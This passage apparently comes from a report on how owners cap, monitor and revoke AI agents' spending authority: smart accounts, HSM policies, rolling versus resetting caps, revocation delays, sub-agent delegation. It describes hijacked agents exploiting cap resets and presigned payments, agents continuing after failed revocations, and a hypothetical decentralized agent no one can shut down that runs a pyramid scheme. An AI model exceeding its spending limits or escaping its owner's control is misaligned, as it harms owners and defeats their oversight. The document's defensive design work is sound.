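3. A bundler, an operator that packs these operations into ordinary transactions, tests whether the account would accept this one and drops it if not.
4. The bundler submits a batch of operations to the EntryPoint, a shared contract that the accounts trust to call them.
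5. The EntryPoint has each account validate its own operation. The owner's account checks the signature and can also check the session key's rules, such as the recipient and amount. If validation fails, the EntryPoint doesn't carry out the operation.
6. The EntryPoint then calls the accounts that passed, and they make their payments.

The bundler can delay the operation but can't alter it, as with any signed payment. If the agent tries to pay 600 dollars, the account rejects the session key's signature. The owner can still make the payment by signing it on her device, since the account accepts her key for any operation.

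The standard sets the order of these steps but leaves the rules to whoever programs the account, so the owner has to trust that program and its settings. With the defaults in Alchemy's *Session Key Supported Permissions*, a new session key can't call any contract or spend the network's own currency, but it never expires. Alchemy also warns customers to cap network fees or require someone else to pay them. Otherwise, a thief with the session key could drain the account through fees.

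The account may have owners besides the hardware key. According to Cantina, which reviews the security of blockchain code, a Coinbase wallet has to add the permission program as an owner before it can use spend permissions. A serious bug in that program could let an agent spend beyond every limit the person signed. A second owner key in a browser would be just as dangerous, because an agent that controlled the browser could change the policy without the hardware signer.

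### Limits in a signing machine

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer, usually in a data center, that stores keys and signs with them. Ledger's product for businesses, Ledger Enterprise, puts the spending policy inside an HSM. Ledger describes the process as follows. A person sets the policy with a hardware device. The HSM checks each payment request against the policy's conditions, which can include the amount, the recipient and the time of day. If the request meets the conditions, the HSM signs it. If not, the payment stops until a person approves it on hardware.

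The HSM checks a payment before signing it, so the account doesn't have to be programmable and this approach also works for bitcoin. But the network receives only a signature, which doesn't show whether the HSM followed the policy. Anyone can inspect a smart account's rules on the blockchain, whereas an HSM customer has to rely on the vendor.

Under Ledger's *Governance rules and whitelists*, each account can have up to four sets of rules for outgoing payments. Each set names the users who can start a payment, and it can restrict recipients, set a minimum and maximum amount, and require approvals. Ledger applies the first rule that fits, so the order matters. In its example, one rule covers 0 to 100 bitcoin and the next covers 100 to 200, so a payment of exactly 100 falls under the first rule. If an administrator put a loose rule for anything up to 200 bitcoin at the top, no stricter rule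 below it would apply to those payments.

These minimum and maximum amounts apply to single payments. Ledger doesn't list a daily total among the building blocks, so the rules presumably don't limit an agent's total spending.

The owner has to trust Ledger's policy software and whoever runs the hardware security module (HSM). Ledger also offers a version customers can run themselves on HSMs certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware. The certificate covers the HSM, so it isn't evidence that the policy software makes the right decisions.

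Another risk is that a single administrator could loosen the rules. Bitnob's *Core Concepts* describes a similar system that checks a payment against rules before a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, signs it. Bitnob has a separate quorum rule for changing these policies.

### Limits in an authenticator beside the agent

Many online services accept a credential instead of checking a signature on each action. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes a background program that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, where the model can't reach them, and signs only for permitted actions. The paper is mainly about coding agents that push code or publish packages, but a payment company could use the same design if it agreed to check the signatures.

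The design has four kinds of key:

| Key | Where it is | What it is for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The person's passkey device | Signing the agent's limits and approving risky actions | Long-lived |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifying the authenticator | The life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key, one for each agent and service | The authenticator's secure hardware | Signing the agent's requests to that service | On a laptop, until the limits expire or someone revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
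| Evidence key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Signing a record of each action | Replaced regularly |

The approver reads a plain-language version of the agent's mandate (Ganesan's term for its signed limits) and signs it with her passkey. A passkey is a login key that signs after its owner confirms with, for example, a fingerprint. The mandate names the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.

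Before the agent acts, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request. The program that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so an attacker who misleads the model can't get a signature for a fake site and use it on the real one. If the action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the approver's own device. The approver's signature covers only that action, and the service checks it along with the agent's.

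Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design and reports no measurements. He or she evaluates it informally, partly by judging how it would have fared in five real incidents. One was a 2025 attack that stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan expects the design would have blocked three incidents and contained the other two. This is plausible for the stolen credentials, since a thief can't copy a key that never leaves the hardware. But Ganesan chose the incidents, and none was a payment fraud.

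The owner has to trust her computer more than she would with a separate signer. Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator access, while Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent may control the whole machine. Most desktop systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so an agent with administrator access could pose as an approved program and act within another agent's mandate. If the owner reads the mandate on the same laptop, the agent could also show her one mandate and have her sign another, as it could if she used a security key without a screen.

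| Where the limits are | Whom the owner has to trust |
|---|---|
| Smart account | The programmers of the account and its permission rules, and anyone else with an owner key |
| HSM | The maker of the policy software and whoever runs the module |
| Authenticator | The makers of the operating system and secure hardware, and each service that checks the signatures |

### What a policy can and cannot judge

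All three designs can act only on facts that a program can check, so even a detailed policy can allow bad purchases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes policies ranging from simple access permissions to limits on each transaction and rules that depend on context.

| What the policy fixes | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most 500 dollars a day | The agent pays 400 dollars for something worth 40 |
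| Recipient | Only three approved sellers | An approved seller delivers an empty file |
| Asset | Only USDC | The agent spends the USDC on the wrong thing |
| Contract | Only one exchange's swap program | The agent swaps at a bad price |
| Time | Weekdays from 9 to 5 | The agent makes a foolish purchase at noon |

*APort Vault* (2026) is a benchmark for controls on agents' payments. At its most permissive level, the policy lets the agent pay up to 50,000 dollars to any recipient, so every completed transfer counts as correct. This is the right way to score a test of enforcement, but a transfer can count as correct even if the owner has paid 50,000 dollars for a worthless service.

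*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) separates the question of what an agent had permission to do from the question of whether the seller delivered. A budget is a poor test of either. In experiments reported in *APEX* (2026), a policy cut agents' spending by 27.3%, or $150, while only 52.8% of requests succeeded. The paper attributes the low success rate to deliberate blocking of requests that exceeded the budget. A budget blocks useful purchases as readily as useless ones, so the saving doesn't show that the agents spent their money better.

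A small spending limit for each seller can contain the loss from a bad seller, but someone still has to review the agent's purchases to find out which seller is bad.

### How a cap lets too much through

Even a simple cap can fail if the program counts spending incorrectly. Zellic's *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful* describes such a bug in a session-key program from Biconomy, a smart-account company. The program compared each transfer with the maximum but didn't record earlier transfers. An agent with a limit of 100 tokens could send 100 tokens repeatedly until its key expired.

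Biconomy has since fixed the bug. Zellic, a security auditor, had rated an attack unlikely because owners were supposed to give session keys only to trusted parties. An AI agent that reads strangers' emails is not a trusted party.

Percentage limits have a similar weakness. BitGo, a custody company, offers rules based on the share of a wallet's balance spent in one transaction. If each payment can take 10% of the remaining balance, ten payments can take 65% of the original balance (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). BitGo also offers limits on the total spent over a period, which would prevent this.

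But how much a hijacked agent can spend depends on when the period starts. The daily limit in MetaMask's *Use native token permissions* resets at the beginning of the next day. If the limit is 500 dollars and the reset comes at midnight, the agent can spend 500 dollars at 23:58 and another 500 at 00:01. Vercel, a web-hosting company, gives a similar example for web traffic, where a limit of five requests a minute lets ten through in about two seconds. Moving the reset to another hour doesn't help, because the attacker can wait for it.

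A rolling window counts spending backward from the current moment, so the limit doesn't reset at midnight. Kova Wallet, an open-source wallet for agents, adds each proposed payment to everything the agent has spent during the window and refuses the payment if the total reaches the limit. With a 24-hour window, an agent that spends its whole allowance at 23:58 has to wait until 23:58 the next evening to spend more.

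A rolling window has to store the time and amount of every recent payment, which costs fees on a blockchain. For web traffic, Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains how to save storage by estimating from the previous period's total. This would be risky for payments. If an agent spends its full daily limit of 500 dollars at 23:58, a wallet that assumes the spending was spread evenly over the day will count only three-quarters of it, or 375 dollars, at 06:00 and allow another 125. The agent can then spend 625 dollars in about six hours.

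### Several agents, one budget

Purchases are harder to count against a limit when an agent delegates its shopping. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent with permission to buy one item. It passes the task to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each sub-agent stays within its own limit, but the owner gets two items.

Ganesan's mandates don't seem to prevent sub-agents from together exceeding a spending limit. A sub-agent's mandate can't cover more services or actions than its parent's, or last longer, but two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission and each use all of it. The owner needs a shared record of how much of the permission is left.

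The record also has to handle simultaneous requests. Suppose 100 dollars remain and two sub-agents each want to spend 80. If both check the balance before either pays, both see 100 dollars, and together they spend 160. Zhou and Zhang solve this by checking the balance and reserving the money in one indivisible step. Once the first sub-agent has reserved its 80 dollars, the second finds only 20 left.

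*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this with agents' spending on language models rather than payments from a wallet. Sub-agents sharing a budget overspent in all 30 runs when they didn't reserve money properly, and in none of 30 runs with a correctly locked counter. Khan also built a tool that prevents the mistake, but an ordinary locked counter did equally well, so the result doesn't depend on the tool.

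Reserving funds can tie up more money than needed when the price isn't known in advance. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost of a model call. When a payment has a fixed price, the program can reserve exactly that amount.

A smart account mostly avoids the race because a blockchain executes transactions one after another. Under ERC-4337, however, the EntryPoint validates every operation in a batch before it executes any of them. If an account checks the cap during validation but records the spending only when it pays, two payments that together exceed the cap could both pass. The 2021 draft tells bundlers to include only one operation per account in each batch. An account that records the spending during validation doesn't have to rely on bundlers to follow this rule.

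Each grant can also have its own spending counter. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that the wallet tracks spending for each grant, so an owner who signs two grants of 500 dollars a day has allowed 1,000. A bank card and a crypto wallet have the same problem, since neither normally has a record of what the agent has spent through the other. The owner can split her budget in advance, such as 300 dollars a day on the card and 200 in the wallet. This keeps the total at 500 dollars a day even if the card and wallet can't share data, but the agent can't use money left on the card for a wallet payment.

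### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A lost reply can break a budget even when every agent reserves its money. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which two agents, A and B, may make one payment each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. After a timeout, the controlling program assumes that A has failed and returns its unused permission to the shared budget.
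4. B uses the returned permission for a second payment.
5. A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments with permission for two.

Zhu and Wang's method keeps counting a payment as spent until there is proof that it failed. If no proof arrives, the owner loses that part of the budget, but the agents can't overspend. The method kept to the budget in small formal models and in tests that deliberately crashed two programs, but Zhu and Wang didn't test it with a real payment service. *AESP* similarly counts outstanding reservations in its totals. *APEX* counts only payments that have settled or that the agent has already used, so simultaneous requests might together exceed the limit unless another check stops them.

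If an agent repeats a purchase after a timeout, a seller can recognize the duplicate by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It might split the order in two or switch to another seller, who has no record of the first attempt. The original payment should therefore stay reserved in the budget, whatever the agent tries next.

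### Authority that runs out

An expiry date makes a grant of authority fail-closed, meaning the agent loses that authority unless the owner renews it with her device. Cancelling a grant early requires someone to notice a problem, but expiry works even if the owner is ill, has lost her device or has forgotten that the agent exists.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-7769*, a bundler can reject an operation whose permission is about to expire, so the agent may lose access slightly early. Zhu and Wang note that expiry doesn't undo a payment the agent has already sent.

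The choice of term is a trade-off between the owner's time and the money at risk. Suppose the agent can spend 500 dollars a day, and an attacker takes control of it just after a renewal without anyone noticing:

| Term | Signatures a year | Most the attacker can spend before expiry (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 500 |
| 1 week | 52 | 3,500 |
| 30 days | About 12 | 15,000 |
| 90 days | About 4 | 45,000 |
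| No expiry | None after the first | No limit except the account's balance |

These figures apply to a rolling window. If the daily counter resets at midnight and a one-week grant starts at noon, the grant covers parts of eight calendar days, so the attacker can spend 4,000 dollars.

Renewing weekly instead of every 90 days requires 48 more signatures a year from the owner and cuts the possible loss by more than 90%. Daily renewal requires another 313 signatures and saves at most 3,000 dollars more. It would probably also become a habit, like the approvals people grant without reading. If the owner renews without looking at what the agent has bought, she may give a hijacked agent another term.

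A short term can also end at the wrong time. If the owner is traveling without her device when the grant expires, the agent can't pay the rent. She can renew early, but if the wallet counts each grant separately, the agent can use both limits while the grants overlap. If she renews a 500-dollar daily limit on Friday and the old grant runs until Sunday, the agent can spend 1,000 dollars a day over the weekend. Starting the new grant when the old one ends prevents the overlap, but the new counter still starts at zero, so the agent could spend 500 dollars just before the change and another 500 just after it.

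The owner can choose the grant's term by dividing the amount she could afford to lose by the daily limit. If she could afford to lose 3,500 dollars, an agent with a limit of 500 dollars a day should have a term of one week, while one with a limit of 50 dollars a day could have 70 days. For a single job, such as booking a trip, the grant can expire when the job should be finished. In Ganesan's similar design for cloud agents, each key lasts for one task.

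## Revoking an agent's authority, from button press to last payment

An expiry date ends an agent's authority even if nobody notices a problem. Revocation can end it sooner, but the agent can keep making payments until the owner notices the problem, finds her device and signs a revocation order, and the order reaches whatever system checks the agent's payments.

### An hour, step by step

Suppose an attacker takes control of an agent that has a session key for a smart account, and makes the first bad payment at 14:20. From the third step on, the sequence below follows Ledger's description of its kill switch. The times are invented.

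1. At 15:05, the owner sees a payment she doesn't recognize.
2. At 15:15, she gets home to the drawer where she keeps her signer.
3. She opens her wallet program, which drafts a high-priority transaction to revoke the agent's permissions.
4. The signer's own screen shows what she is about to revoke. She reads it and presses the buttons at 15:19.
5. The wallet program broadcasts the signed revocation.
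6. The network confirms it before 15:20, and the account stops accepting the session key.
7. The agent drafts another payment, and the network rejects it.

The account accepts the revoke command only from the owner's signer, and the agent can regain its authority only if the owner approves a new grant. An attacker who controls the agent therefore can't undo the revocation. But if the wallet program runs on the agent's computer, the attacker may be able to interfere with the third step. The program could send the device a transaction that gives the agent more authority, and the owner might approve it in her hurry to press the button.

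### How immediate is "immediately"?

According to Ledger's glossary, pressing the button produces a signature for a blockchain transaction, and the account changes only "upon confirmation". Ledger also says in that entry that a press "immediately revokes" every permission the agent holds, and contrasts this with digital commands, which are vulnerable to interception and network congestion. But the revocation is itself a digital command. Although the hardware prevents anyone else from forging it, congestion can delay it, and an agent that controls the owner's computer can discard it before it reaches the network. The owner would then have to send it from another machine.

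The delay is usually short. The target time between blocks is 12 seconds on Ethereum, 2 seconds on Coinbase's network Base, and about 0.4 seconds on Solana, though a transaction can miss several blocks when a network is busy. The account rejects the session key as soon as a block includes the revocation, even though that block isn't final yet. Finality normally takes 13 minutes or more on Ethereum, and in rare cases a block can drop out of the chain before then.

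An attacker may try to use those seconds to make one more payment. A revocation often sits in a public waiting pool before a block includes it, so a program watching the pool could offer a higher fee to have the payment processed first. Marking the revocation as high priority presumably means offering a high fee too. If the fee comes from the account and the agent has spent all the ether there, the owner has to send more before she can revoke the agent's authority.

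In the example, confirmation takes less than one minute of the 60. The owner would save far more time by getting an alert at 14:25 or carrying a hardware signer in her bag than by speeding up confirmation.

### Three ways to cut an agent off

On-chain revocation is one of three common ways to revoke an agent's authority. The second is to set up the account so that both the agent and a server must sign each payment. The owner cuts the agent off by telling the server to stop signing. This takes a single message and no confirmation, so it can work in well under a second. Unlike on-chain revocation, it also fails closed, because the agent can't pay if the server goes down.

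The owner has to trust the server's operator, though. She can check a revocation on the blockchain herself, but she can't see whether a server has stopped signing. The server also can't take back a signature. If the agent collected ten signed payments at 15:18, it may still be able to submit them at 15:30.

The third route is to cancel the agent's access token. This is difficult because several servers may accept the same token, and each must be notified that it is no longer valid. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The login system records the revocation, queues a notice, gets an acknowledgment from a receiving computer, and gets the notice stored there. Then every gateway that controls access to a tool has to start refusing the token, and finally no further action may take effect.

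Researchers tested what happens when the process breaks down after the fourth stage. They used eight gateways and two receiving computers, each passing notices to four of the gateways, and blocked the link between one receiving computer and its gateways. That computer still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so every signal to the login system indicated success, but its four gateways let through all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the link worked, no calls got through.

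The figure of 112 out of 225, or about half, reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the two computers, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail. The experiment shows that a revocation can be acknowledged and still fail completely at some gateways. Liu and colleagues also prove that nobody who sees only the first four stages can tell such a failure from a successful revocation.

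Another test used an agent that chose its own actions and could react to a refusal. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When it didn't, the agent made 344 calls and changed files or database records 145 times. None of these tests involved payments, but a payment company with several servers could have the same fault.

The specification in *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires revocation to take effect immediately at every endpoint, but a server that has lost its connection won't receive the notice. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) discusses two remedies. A server can check the agent's token with a central service before each action, which slows every payment. Or tokens can expire after about five minutes, after which a revoked agent can't get a new one. A server that missed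 the notice would then accept the old token for at most about five minutes.

Destroying the agent's keys is more thorough than cancelling its tokens. In Ganesan's authenticator design, a revocation at the login provider destroys the matching keys in secure hardware. But the authenticator receives notice of the revocation through the same signaling standard that Liu and colleagues tested, so this method also works only if the notice arrives.

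| Route | Time from order to effect | What has to work | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chain revocation | Usually seconds | The network, a connection to it, and money for the fee | Payments that a block includes first |
| Co-signing server stops | Often under a second | The connection to the server, and its operator's honesty | Payments the server has already signed |
| Cancelled access token | From under a second to the rest of the token's life | Notice to every server, or a fresh check before each payment | Requests to servers that missed the notice |

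An owner who has both a co-signing server and a smart account could first use the server to stop the agent quickly, then revoke the agent's authority on-chain, where she can check the result.

### How much the agent can spend first

The owner can work out her greatest direct loss before anything goes wrong:

loss ≤ min(B, A) + F

B is the account's balance when the first bad payment leaves. A is the most that the spending cap allows between that payment and the moment the revocation takes effect. F is the total of in-flight payments, meaning those already sent but not yet final, if the cap hasn't counted them. (If F comes out of the same account, the whole loss still can't exceed B.)

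In the hijack above, the cap is 500 dollars an hour, the account holds 10,000 dollars, and the delay is 60 minutes, from 14:20 to 15:20. If the cap covers a rolling hour, the attacker can spend 500 dollars before the revocation. If the cap resets on the hour, the attacker can spend 500 dollars before 15:00 and another 500 after, for a total of 1,000. With 120 dollars of uncounted payments in flight, the bounds rise to 620 and 1,120 dollars.

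The table shows the same calculation for other delays, leaving out in-flight payments and assuming a balance large enough not to matter.

| Delay before revocation takes effect | Most under a rolling cap (dollars) | Most under a cap that resets on the hour (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 500 | 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 hours | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| 8 hours (a night's sleep) | 4,000 | 4,500 |
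| 60 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | 30,000 | 30,500 |

Cutting the delay from 60 minutes to 10 doesn't lower the maximum loss, because an attacker can take the whole hourly allowance in one payment. Against such an attacker, revocation protects only the allowances for later hours. A shorter delay helps more when a malfunctioning agent loses money slowly. An agent that wastes 5 dollars a minute would lose 300 dollars in an hour but only 50 in 10 minutes.

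The bound leaves out money the agent has moved but not yet spent. Under Base's spend permissions, the agent can draw its allowance to its own address. If it has drawn $500 by 15:20, revocation stops the next withdrawal, but the agent still controls the $500. This money counts toward the cap, so it doesn't raise the bound, but the owner shouldn't assume it will come back if unspent.

### Payments already on their way

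Whether a payment sent just before a revocation goes through depends on when the agent's authority is last checked. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives an example from software, in which a person approves the release of a program and then withdraws the approval. The release system confirms that the program hasn't changed but doesn't check that the approval still stands, so it publishes the program without permission. The paper proposes checking authority again in the same step that makes the action permanent. A smart account can do this because it runs its rules when it pays, but a payment company that checks the agent's authority at 15:19 and sends the money at 15:21 can miss a revocation made in between.

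The check can also come too early if an account deliberately delays large payments to give the owner time to object. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a delay. Alice has let her agent trade up to 50,000 dollars, but any trade above 10,000 dollars must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, before it can execute. The agent submits a trade for the full 50,000, and Alice submits a revocation five blocks later. Transactions in the example become final after 20 blocks, so her revocation is final at block 25. When the trade is due to execute at block 64, the account detects the revocation and rejects the trade.

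Alice has only about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to submit a revocation that will be final before the delay ends. If she submits it at block 50, it becomes final at block 70, six blocks too late, and Ramil and colleagues concede in the example that she could then lose the race. The conclusion of the proof behind this example, that any revocation submitted before the delay ends will be final in time, is therefore too strong. On Ethereum, finality normally takes at least 64 blocks, so Alice would have no time at all if the account waited for a final revocation. She would have nearly the full 13 minutes if it acted on the latest block.

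The delay also applies only to trades above $10,000, so the account needs a separate limit on the total of smaller trades, as with approval thresholds.

Revoking an agent's authority does not recover a payment that is already final. On a blockchain, the owner can only ask the recipient to return the money, although the issuer of a digital dollar can sometimes freeze the funds. Some bank payments can be recalled.

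### When has an agent really stopped?

An agent that has worked for several weeks may have scheduled payments, placed orders through other companies, and asked other agents to finish jobs. Zhou and Zhang point out that such a job can outlast the approval behind it. Khan (2026) tested six popular agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that their built-in stop controls did not reliably prevent later effects.

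*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should cancel an agent's credentials and stop its pending jobs without closing the owner's account. This is the right standard, but the owner needs a way to check whether it has been met.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a condition called "root-scoped authorization quiescence." The root is the original grant from which an agent and its helpers get their authority. The system reaches quiescence when nothing can use that grant to cause a new effect and there is a record of every effect that services accepted under it before the cutoff. Other work can continue if it is authorized by a separate grant.

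Suppose an agent has reserved a hotel room and left a message in a queue telling another program to pay for it. The owner cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process end. All three steps succeed, but the other program then reads the message and pays the hotel.

To prevent this, Zhu and Wang separate two steps that people usually treat as one. First, in the root cut, a central ledger retires the old grant so that nobody can derive new permissions from it. Then each service that can carry out an action, such as a payment, installs a fence that rejects any request relying on the old grant, even one already in a queue. Each service then reports what it accepted before its fence went up. Someone also has to account for every message between services, because two services can both report having no work left while a job is traveling from one to the other.

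The result is one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every fence is in place, and the records account for all earlier work.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows that something can still act under the old grant.
- **Indeterminate:** some evidence is missing or contradictory.

If a payment company doesn't answer before the request times out, the owner can't assume that the agent has stopped there.

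The researchers built a test program and ran it on 17 cases. In three, the same kind of late effect, already scheduled, got through, twice after a cancellation alone and once after a root cut without a fence. In the two cases that used the cut and the fence together, the program rejected the late effect. It also rejected the effect after a restart and when an outdated process tried to act. All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed, and it rejected all 44 records they had altered to hide a violation.

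These tests check whether the program follows its own rules. They ran locally, with harmless records instead of payments and no real bank, wallet or agent platform. The comparison does isolate the fence as the step that stops a late payment. But a company that offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check pending work can contribute only an "indeterminate" result, so an owner whose agent uses one such company may never get a positive verdict. She can still list every service where her agent can place an order and check each one after a revocation.

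### Helpers with authority of their own

An agent can pass authority to sub-agents, and they may pass it on again. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, ask who should lose authority when someone withdraws one of these delegations. (Liu and Yu also worked on the gateway experiment above.)

Suppose a travel agent and a household agent use the same payment agent, which uses a currency agent. The owner withdraws the travel agent's permission to use the payment agent. The household agent still needs the payment agent to pay the electricity bill, so the payment agent and the currency agent should keep working. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop them both.

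VERA treats the agents as points in a network and each delegation as a link, or edge. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the owner. If G is the network, e is the withdrawn link and reach(G) is the set of agents with such a path, the agents that lose authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without", so this is everyone who had a path before the withdrawal but not after it. In the example, nobody loses authority.

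The opposite mistake is to cut off too few agents. If a payment agent passes a job to a currency agent at another company, a system that searches only the first company's records will miss the currency agent. A third mistake is to check each withdrawal separately when the owner withdraws two delegations at once. Withdrawing either the travel agent's link or the household agent's link alone leaves the payment agent with a path, so a program that checks them separately will cut off no agents, even though the payment agent has no path once both links are gone. This shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of withdrawals from random networks.

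The researchers also recorded 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a common framework, and replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation. Cutting off everything downstream gave the right answer 35.7% of the time. Using only one company's records was right 49% of the time and missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary. VERA was right every time, but the researchers used its rule to define the right answer, so this shows that the program works, not that owners would want its results. The researchers chose the 25 combinations of workflow and input and ran each 20 times, so the percentages don't describe agents in general.

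Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. For 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signed proof took under half a second. But VERA covers only who should lose authority. Liu and colleagues don't address how long a revocation takes to reach everyone, which is where the gateways failed in the other experiment.

An owner who thinks an attacker has taken over the payment agent itself needs to cut that agent off completely, whatever other work this interrupts. Withdrawing a single delegation, as VERA does, would leave the payment agent working for the household agent. The researchers accept that broader revocation suits a stolen key. In an emergency, it makes sense to revoke too much first and restore the uncompromised agents afterward, provided that stopping them does no serious harm.

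Even with a perfect map of delegations, revoking the main agent's session key doesn't stop a sub-agent from using its own credentials or money, such as a prepaid card or 100 dollars the main agent sent to its wallet. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing safeguard called a heartbeat, a regular signal from the main agent to the sub-agent. The sub-agent's credential lapses if the signal stops, so with a signal every minute, the sub-agent could keep acting for about a minute after the main agent is gone. A hijacked main agent could keep sending the signal, however, so the owner still has to stop that agent or cancel its right to send the signal. A heartbeat also can't retrieve money already in the sub-agent's wallet.

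### When stopping does the damage

Revoking an agent's authority can also do harm by stopping a payment that needs to be made. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Kolt's observation that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause significant economic loss.

Suppose a trading agent buys 20,000 dollars of ether and plans to sell a futures contract for the same amount, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. If the owner revokes the agent's authority after the first trade but before the second, she holds the ether without the offsetting contract. A 10% fall in the price then costs her 2,000 dollars, as much as an attacker could take in four hours under a rolling cap of 500 dollars an hour.

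Loans can cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent has borrowed 6,000 dollars against 10,000 dollars of ether, and the lending program sells the ether if the debt exceeds 80% of the ether's value, which happens when the ether falls to 7,500 dollars. The agent had been watching the price and would have repaid part of the loan in time. With the agent cut off and the owner asleep, the program sells the ether. If it charges a penalty of 5% on the full debt, she loses 300 dollars and the chance to wait for the price to recover.

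*AESP* is a payment protocol that lets anyone tighten an agent's permissions without the hardware key. This works well for an agent that buys office supplies, because the worst result of a false alarm is a late delivery. For these two agents, though, a false alarm could do more harm than the attack it was meant to prevent.

The owner can instead freeze the agent's authority, which suspends it but keeps the grant on record, so she can restore it if the alarm was false. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "suspended" and "retired" credentials, so that stopping an agent doesn't also delete the record of what it did. While it lasts, though, a freeze does the same damage to an open loan as a final revocation.

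Exit-only permission lets the agent reduce risk but not add to it. In the loan example, the agent could repay the debt and return any remaining money to the owner's address, but nothing else. In the unprotected ether example, it could sell the ether for digital dollars. A smart account can enforce these limits if it checks the program being called, the recipient and the amount.

The exits need limits too, because a hijacked agent with permission to sell ether could sell $20,000 worth to its attacker for $200. To prevent this, the account would have to enforce a minimum price taken from a source the agent can't influence. Repaying a loan is safer because the money goes toward the owner's debt. It would be sensible to allow repayments by default and let the agent sell only through approved exchanges at close to the market price.

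The remaining choice is to revoke all the agent's authority and have the owner close the open positions herself, signing each step on her device. A hijacked agent can't exploit this directly, but the owner needs a list of what is open, what is due and how urgent it is, and that list shouldn't come from the agent. A separate program can list blockchain loans because they are publicly visible, but finding orders placed with other companies may require a call to each one. Handover also fails if the owner is asleep or doesn't understand futures contracts.

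These options can follow one another. An automatic alarm could restrict a trading agent to exit-only permission within seconds, without waiting for the owner. The owner could then restore the agent if the alarm was false, or close the remaining positions and revoke the agent's authority permanently. The exit-only rules need to be in place before the alarm goes off, because writing them during an attack would take longer than pressing the button. For an agent that only pays bills, revocation alone is simpler and does little harm.

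### Wallets that no person can switch off

Every method above assumes that a person holds a key with more authority than the agent's. Marino and Juels (2026) warn in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that some agents may have no such person above them. Developers can already run agents on a decentralized network of trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of processors that hide data even from the machine's owner. If an agent creates its wallet key inside one of these environments and nobody else has a copy, no hardware signer can revoke its access to the money.

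Switching off one machine might not stop the agent, because another could run it. If every machine shut down, the money could become unreachable for everyone. In the loss bound, the delay before revocation has no limit, so the owner could lose the whole balance, and the agent could also earn more money and spend it.

Marino and Juels describe a hypothetical agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency. It sets up a pyramid scheme as a program on a blockchain, and the scheme keeps attracting victims after people discover it. If the agent is also decentralized, it may be impossible to take down either the agent or the scheme. Marino and Juels also mention Terminal of Truths, an AI agent whose holdings of one crypto token rose above a million dollars, but an agent can have a valuable wallet while a person keeps the key.

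Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is too strong, as other parts of their paper show. The issuers of USDC and Tether, two large digital dollars, can freeze them at particular addresses, and exchanges can refuse to convert an agent's coins into ordinary money. Marino and Juels acknowledge these controls but argue that an agent could learn to avoid them, for example by using exchanges with weak identity checks or by swapping its digital dollars for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. They also acknowledge other exceptions, including at least one occasion when Ethereum was rolled back, and "escape hatches" that let people stop or change a blockchain program.

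The person who launched the agent can ask the issuer to freeze the money but can't trigger the freeze directly, and the issuer may need hours or days to decide. A freeze also leaves the money where it is.

Marino and Juels call on researchers to study spending limits, extra required signatures and kill switches for programs that agents create. They note that many of these safeguards must be in place before the agent gets access to the money. A developer could put the funds in a smart account whose highest authority is a person's hardware key, and give the agent in the isolated processor only a session key. The owner could then stop the agent from spending the account's money, even if it kept running where nobody could read its memory or shut it down. If the owner has already sent funds to a wallet whose only key is inside the agent, she can't add this arrangement without the agent's signature.

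## Lost keys, stolen keys and several key-holders

If a single hardware key outranks the agent's, control of the account depends on that device and the person who holds it. Suppose the owner leaves her signer on a train. If the agent needs her signature for every payment, the system fails closed, and neither she nor the agent can make payments. If the agent instead has a session key with a limit of 500 dollars a day, the system fails open, and the agent goes on spending because she can no longer revoke its key.

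The table assumes one device and no backup.

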